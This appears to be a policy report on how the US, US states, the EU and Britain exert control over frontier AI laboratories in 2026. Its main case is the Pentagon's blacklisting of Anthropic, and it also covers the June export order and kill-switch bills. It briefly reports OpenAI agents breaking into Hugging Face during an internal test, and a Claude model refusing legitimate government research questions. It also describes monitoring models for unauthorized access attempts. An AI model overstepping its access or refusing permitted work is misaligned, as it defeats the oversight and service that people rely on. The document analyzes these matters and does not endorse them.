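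AI Impacts, a research group, took the opposite approach and looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from, because of harms that would not soon fall on the people deciding. It found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then picked promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on this case and two others, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He counts hesitation and caution as well as refusal, a standard broad enough to include nuclear power even though many countries built nuclear power stations.

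Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has the longest list, about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that states and companies have left many promising technologies unbuilt, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. He calls the list preliminary and says many cases need much more analysis. Restraint can be hard to tell from ordinary failure. Early electric cars, one of his examples, may have lost to gasoline cars mostly because their batteries were poor.

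Neither approach shows how often control succeeds. Leung chose technologies that had grown into mature industries, which excludes any that a government stopped early. AI Impacts and Maas looked specifically for cases of restraint. Nobody has counted how many tempting technologies have ever existed, so Maas's 160 cases could mean that people held back from 80 percent of them, if there were 200, or 4 percent, if there were 4,000. Secrecy can also hide successful control. If Diffie and Hellman had not rediscovered public-key cryptography, Britain's suppression of it would have succeeded completely, and no researcher would have known to put it on a list.

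### Five technologies compared

| Technology | Who funds the work | Physical bottleneck | Civilian demand | Visibility | Foreign alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1940s | Government | Strong: enriched uranium and plutonium | None for bombs, little for nuclear power | High: huge plants, test explosions | None until 1949 |
| Cryptography, 1990s | Mostly companies | None: runs on ordinary computers | High | Low | Many |
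| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Mostly government, then companies too | Weak: special enzymes, soon on sale | High from about 1980 | Low | Many |
| Gain-of-function research | Mostly government | Weak: virus samples and secure laboratories | Almost none | Low until publication | Several countries |
| Frontier AI | Mostly companies | Strong for training, weaker for running a copied model | Very high | Data centers are visible, their purpose is not | Chinese laboratories, somewhat behind |

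Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research make the most useful comparison because they had similar funding and equipment. The government loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as the work proved safe and a market developed. It tightened its rules on gain-of-function research, which had almost no market and which some people blamed for a pandemic. The United States could impose both sets of rules without new legislation because it funded much of the work. It funds little frontier AI work, so this form of control is mostly unavailable for AI.

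Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Frontier AI has both a bottleneck like uranium and a market even larger than the one that defeated the controls on encryption, a combination none of the earlier technologies had.

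## Two cases from 2026: the US government and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice used existing law against Anthropic. The first case began as a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models, and was still in court in December. In the second, an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models for most of the second half of June. Because both cases left dated documents, they are more direct evidence of how officials deal with a frontier laboratory than theory or nuclear history is.

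### What Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the military dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin signed it on August 27, and most of the facts in it were undisputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model already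 running on military systems.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

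Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

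### Ten days in February and March

- **February 24.** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- **February 26.** Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.
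- **February 27.** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
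- **March 3.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic received the next day.
- **March 4.** Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal.
- **March 5.** The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the country, while the designation treated it as a danger to military systems. He chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the government could force a laboratory to drop its terms of use.

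### Two laws against risky suppliers

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, after senators warned in 2010 that hostile suppliers could insert malicious code into military systems. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers prime contractors and subcontractors but defines the risk more broadly.

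| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard the challenge | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, rehearing requested |

Neither law let Hegseth forbid defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic on non-military work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this part of his announcement.

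### What the designation did in practice

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's order within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

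On March 26 Lin suspended the measures before her court. On April 8 the Washington appeals court left the other designation in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

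The government continued to rely on Anthropic. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. In September the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

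Anthropic also attracted investors despite the dispute. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael said on CNBC the next day that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much wider than the two in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

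### One set of facts, two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In it he argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that openly arguing about contract terms is not sabotage, so the company did not meet the definition in section 3252.

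The Pentagon had also skipped several of the law's safeguards. It never explained why milder measures would not work. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it while he was negotiating the contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. She rejected Anthropic's argument, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

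The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved unclear wording in the government's favor because national security was involved, and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires malicious intent.

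By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already on military systems. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply altered versions later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer government researchers, and an objection Anthropic was said to have made to a military operation. Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same two incidents. The refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed executive had questioned how the military used Claude, and Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

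The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply-chain risk, because the laws they apply define it differently. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials were retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, whereas the Washington majority found that they were responding to its refusal to accept a contract term and that the order was unrelated to its advocacy.

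On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive three times since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

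If the ruling stands, it could affect many other companies. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for government contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Most frontier models refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could apparently treat such a refusal as a supply-chain risk even if the developer only meant to make the model safer.

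### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of customers. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, describes an order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

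The government said little publicly about its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was concerned that people could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use in cybersecurity.

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone "to ensure compliance". Keeping them on for Americans only would have meant checking each user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

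Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said it had received only verbal evidence, that the weakness was narrow, and that other companies' public models could do the same things. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The company argued that almost no laboratory could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

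These objections do not settle whether the order was justified. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down the problem, and it had conceded at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. The government may have had information it did not share. It did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts.

The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30, and Anthropic restored access. The directive had lasted 18 days and ended without a court ruling on whether export law allowed it.

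### Use, access and development

In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth wanted to decide how the military could use a model it had already bought. He did not try to stop Anthropic from training new models or selling them to the public. The designation then restricted purchases by the Pentagon and its contractors. It could still affect development indirectly, because the appeals court found that the risk lay in how Anthropic trains Claude. A laboratory that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

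The June order was about access. For 18 days, the government had much of the authority over the release of two models, but did not own them or have custody of them.

The bar on foreign employees went further, because laboratories use their own models in research. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa had helped build Mythos 5. From that Friday evening she could no longer run it, so she could not test its safeguards or repair the weakness that worried the government, though an American colleague legally could. She could still use older models and work on the next model, since the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

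The order therefore interfered with research without stopping it. Anthropic did not say how many employees it affected, and its statement does not mention the usual exception for permanent residents. A longer order that also covered unreleased models would have been much more serious, because Anthropic would have had to divide its research teams by nationality. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus thought even the actual order might persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. jhallard expects a takeover to cause the same loss of talent, but there is no evidence that the order had this effect in June.

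### Nationalization, contract dispute, regulation or retaliation?

Some people see the beginnings of nationalization in these events. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that reading, since using the Act would have given the state control over the terms on which a private company supplied its product. The later ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products fits it poorly, because a government that wants to take over a laboratory does not usually forbid its own agencies to use the laboratory's products. The June order came closer, but it fell short of soft nationalization because the government gained no say over Anthropic's research program, management or revenue.

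The Pentagon case makes more sense as a contract dispute, at least at first. Hegseth's rule on lawful uses applied to every AI supplier, and any customer may reject a seller's terms. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

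But the Pentagon could have ended the contract dispute by buying from another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Trump's order also covered agencies not involved in the dispute, and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business. Those measures are hard to explain unless the government wanted to punish the company. The narrower order under the 2018 act is easier to defend, since a department that distrusts a supplier has some reason to keep its contractors from using it on military work.

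OpenAI said in July that its agreements with the Pentagon prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those for which it blacklisted Anthropic. That supports the charge of retaliation, unless OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already forbids. Amodei seems to have thought they were weak, since he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

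Retaliation is a less convincing explanation of the June order, because the government also delayed a new OpenAI model around that time and withdrew the order on Anthropic in less than three weeks. Several officials and advisers had publicly attacked Anthropic, and some observers cited by Kahn saw the order as a continuation of those attacks. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

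The order looks most like improvised safety regulation. Anthropic had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Worried officials had no licensing law for AI, so they used export law, which covers only foreigners. As a safety measure, the order was poorly targeted, because an American criminal could do as much harm with Fable 5 as a foreign one.

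### What two cases can show

These cases show that, without a new law, the executive branch can exclude a laboratory from military work within days and get a model off the market in an evening. Courts are much slower. Lin's preliminary injunction took four weeks and her final ruling six months, while the June order ended before any judge could review it.

The two cases also show a limit to this kind of pressure. Nine months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic still had not accepted the Pentagon's terms, although it had lost military business and faced a threat of prosecution. It obeyed the June export order at once, probably because violating such an order is a crime, while a company may legally refuse a contract. The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI and other suppliers, so it had less need to compel Anthropic. If only one laboratory had a model that the military considered essential, Hegseth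 might have carried out his other threat.

Two cases cannot show how often governments will act like this, and these two are not independent. Both involve the same company and many of the same officials, and the first dispute may have influenced the second. Anthropic is also unusual in that it publicizes the dangers of its models and argues openly with the administration, which makes a clash more likely. Companies that quietly accept the government's terms leave no lawsuit to study, so officials probably rely less on coercion, and get more by asking, than the public record suggests.

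## Rules for the whole industry in the United States and Europe

The US government has done much less to bind frontier developers as a group than to restrict Anthropic alone. In early December 2026, its main measures for the whole industry were a voluntary review before release and a voluntary accord on audits. The binding rules came from a few American states and the European Union.

### From the order of 2023 to the order of June 2026

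In 2023 the Biden White House got leading developers to promise to test their systems before releasing them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). That October, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI (2023), which required companies to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and for more than a year his administration mostly removed rules.

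The White House invited AI executives to a late May 2026 signing of an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a new model before its release to selected partners, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

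The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out the following procedure:

1. Officials test how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefense, using classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
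4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may wait longer. Biden's reporting threshold was a published number, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company could work out for itself whether it was covered, whereas under Trump's order it may have to ask.

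The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

Levi and colleagues add that a company that stays out may find it harder to become a trusted partner or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

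### An unpublished rulebook

On August 4 the White House presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together its contents from sources and press reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and several officials from different agencies review it.

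The framework apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese open models that worry US officials most. Developers of open-weight models avoid a review as a result, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

During the review, the submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have limited access to it. If so, the framework restricts development as well as release. A laboratory that uses its newest model to write code for the next one could lose much of that help for a month. The rule would also address what companies do with a model before releasing it, which many earlier proposals ignored.

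Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. That overstates the published facts, since a company can still legally release a model without submitting it. But his criticism of the secrecy is fair, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally without knowing which models are covered or what counts as a bad result. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that this work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it.

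### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to gain unauthorized access to computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

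The accord covers training, which the June order mostly does not. But each layer depends on the company. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing, and the companies are to meet regularly to set their own standards. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the board could stop the work, but the accord gives no official the power to do so.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also helps lead it. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

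Its main task is to write a report within 120 days, so the deadline is in February 2027 or later. Under its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it is to consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. The report must also cover the harm that too much regulation could do.

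Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited financial regulation as a model because regulators and banks worked together to find ways to measure risk. But financial regulators also have legal powers. A bank that does badly in the Federal Reserve's annual stress test may have to hold more capital and restrict its dividends, while a laboratory that does badly in an audit under the accord faces no comparable consequence.

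Officials met the six companies again on December 3 and agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company forms its internal team, hires its auditor and announces a process for putting the controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027,** it has minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

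These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. It will be much harder to judge whether the auditor had enough access to find anything.

### What S. 2938 would do

The bill closest to the subject of nationalization is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would pay at least $1 million in fines per day of violation.

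A year of such fines would total at least $365 million. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026, but the bill sets no upper limit.

The program would also have to propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Officials would only submit these options to Congress, which would have to pass another law to authorize any takeover and pay for it. Still, a department that had spent years testing frontier models, and perhaps held copies of their weights, would be much better prepared to run a laboratory than any department is today.

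The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary laboratory from earlier sections, submits a model and the testers conclude that it helps people make nerve gas. They send Larkfield a report and tell Congress, but Larkfield has met its obligations and may release the model. The ban on deployment covers only access for outsiders, so a company that refused to take part could keep using its model internally while its fines accumulated.

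### Bills for an emergency stop

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, several members of Congress proposed creating a legal power to stop dangerous AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the developer offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

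Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, goes further in regulating development. It would license independent organizations to assess the laboratories, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then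 go to court, according to a summary from Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties would run up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

Emergency orders under the act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the law had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export rules against Anthropic on those grounds, though it might still have cited an ordinary national security concern. The act would therefore give the government a stronger power than it has now but less freedom to adapt other laws to the same purpose.

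Even a much simpler proposal stalled in the Senate. Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether it would apply to software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy thought that would only cause delay.

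### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Requiring approval would be a form of licensing, which Trump chose not to create in his June order.

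By Hashim's figures, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 11 Senate Republicans and 29 House Republicans if everyone votes. So a strong bill is much more likely to reach Trump's desk than to become law without his signature. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, because Trump hates losing and the companies will soften their opposition. But Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor" of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

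National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious and expects oversight before legislation. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one for banks. Some want stricter measures, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to start with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

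The new majorities can do some things without Trump. In December, while their party was still in the minority, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas, which they can use to find out what happened in a training run but not to stop one.

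Bills from the outgoing Congress, including S. 2938, expire on January 3 unless they pass first. Lieu wants his bill enacted before then. If it isn't, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

### State laws and the effort to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and they must tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. A violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million. A company can also break the law by failing to follow its published plan, so previously voluntary commitments become enforceable when the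 company includes them in the plan.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. The California and New York laws rely on disclosure and fines, and neither requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with his policy (Edwards 2026, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*). These measures put pressure on the states, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

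Congress can override state laws, and in June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed doing so for three years. Their draft would also have made the leading laboratories open up their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would also stop states from adding duties on matters it covers, such as audits and incident reports.

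The dispute has since shifted to whether a federal rule should be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gave laboratories ten days to report an incident. A ceiling would stop New York from demanding a report in three days, while a floor would let New York keep its rule and change only California's slower deadline. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was closer to a ceiling. On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan published a new outline that would keep the more protective state laws.

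A single federal standard would spare companies from following several sets of state rules, which is hardest for small companies. But the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, so overriding them before Congress passes a strong federal law would leave very little regulation of them.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest rules now in force in the West. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the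 model against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $47 billion, the maximum is about $1.4 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

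By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months. Its investigations under other technology laws have often taken more than a year, so it is too early to judge from fines how strictly it will enforce this law.

The Act mostly governs access to the European market. It generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on sale, although a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. If the Commission ordered Larkfield to withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but Larkfield could keep training the model's successor in Texas. The order would still be expensive for a company with many European customers, which might then change the model everywhere.

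Britain has no frontier AI law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release with the companies' agreement. Levi and colleagues consider this government role more established than the American one. The institute can tell a company and ministers that a model is dangerous, but it cannot block the model's release.

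### Who can stop a model

| Measure | Status | Binding? | Acts on | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Yes, for reports | Training | Nobody in government |
| June 2026 order and August framework | In force | No | Release, some internal use | The company |
| September 2026 accord | In force | No | Training and release | The company |
| California and New York laws | In force; New York from January 2027 | Yes | Mostly release | The company; the state can fine it |
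| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Mostly release | The Commission, within the EU |
| British testing | In force | No | Release | The company |
| S. 2938 | Proposed | Would be | Training and release | Release banned only if the developer will not take part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Would be | Use | Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Would be | Development and release | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |

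No federal measure in force in December 2026 lets an official halt a training run, and none of the US interventions described so far, including the June export directive, halted one. Of the bills in the table, the FRONTIER Act would most directly give officials that power.

A power to halt training would also be hard to use well. Officials would need to know that a training run was under way and have some evidence of danger before the model was finished. Most current reporting rules provide little of this information because they focus on models about to be released or incidents that have already happened.

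### Do the companies write their own rules?

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes tests for severe risks, public reports, outside audits and conditions for selling to the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the blueprint's obligations, though presented as a list, have to be put in place in order and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, an auditor cannot certify that a company tested a model properly until someone has defined a proper test, and reports from different companies can be compared only if the companies measure the same things. If the government lacks the staff to set these standards, the laboratories will probably set them.

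That is already happening under the accord, whose signatories set their own standards. They also attended the White House's presentation of its unpublished framework in August, while many smaller developers did not. The charge that companies write their own rules is therefore largely accurate for the voluntary federal measures. But officials had reason to consult the companies, because few people outside the laboratories know how to test a frontier model.

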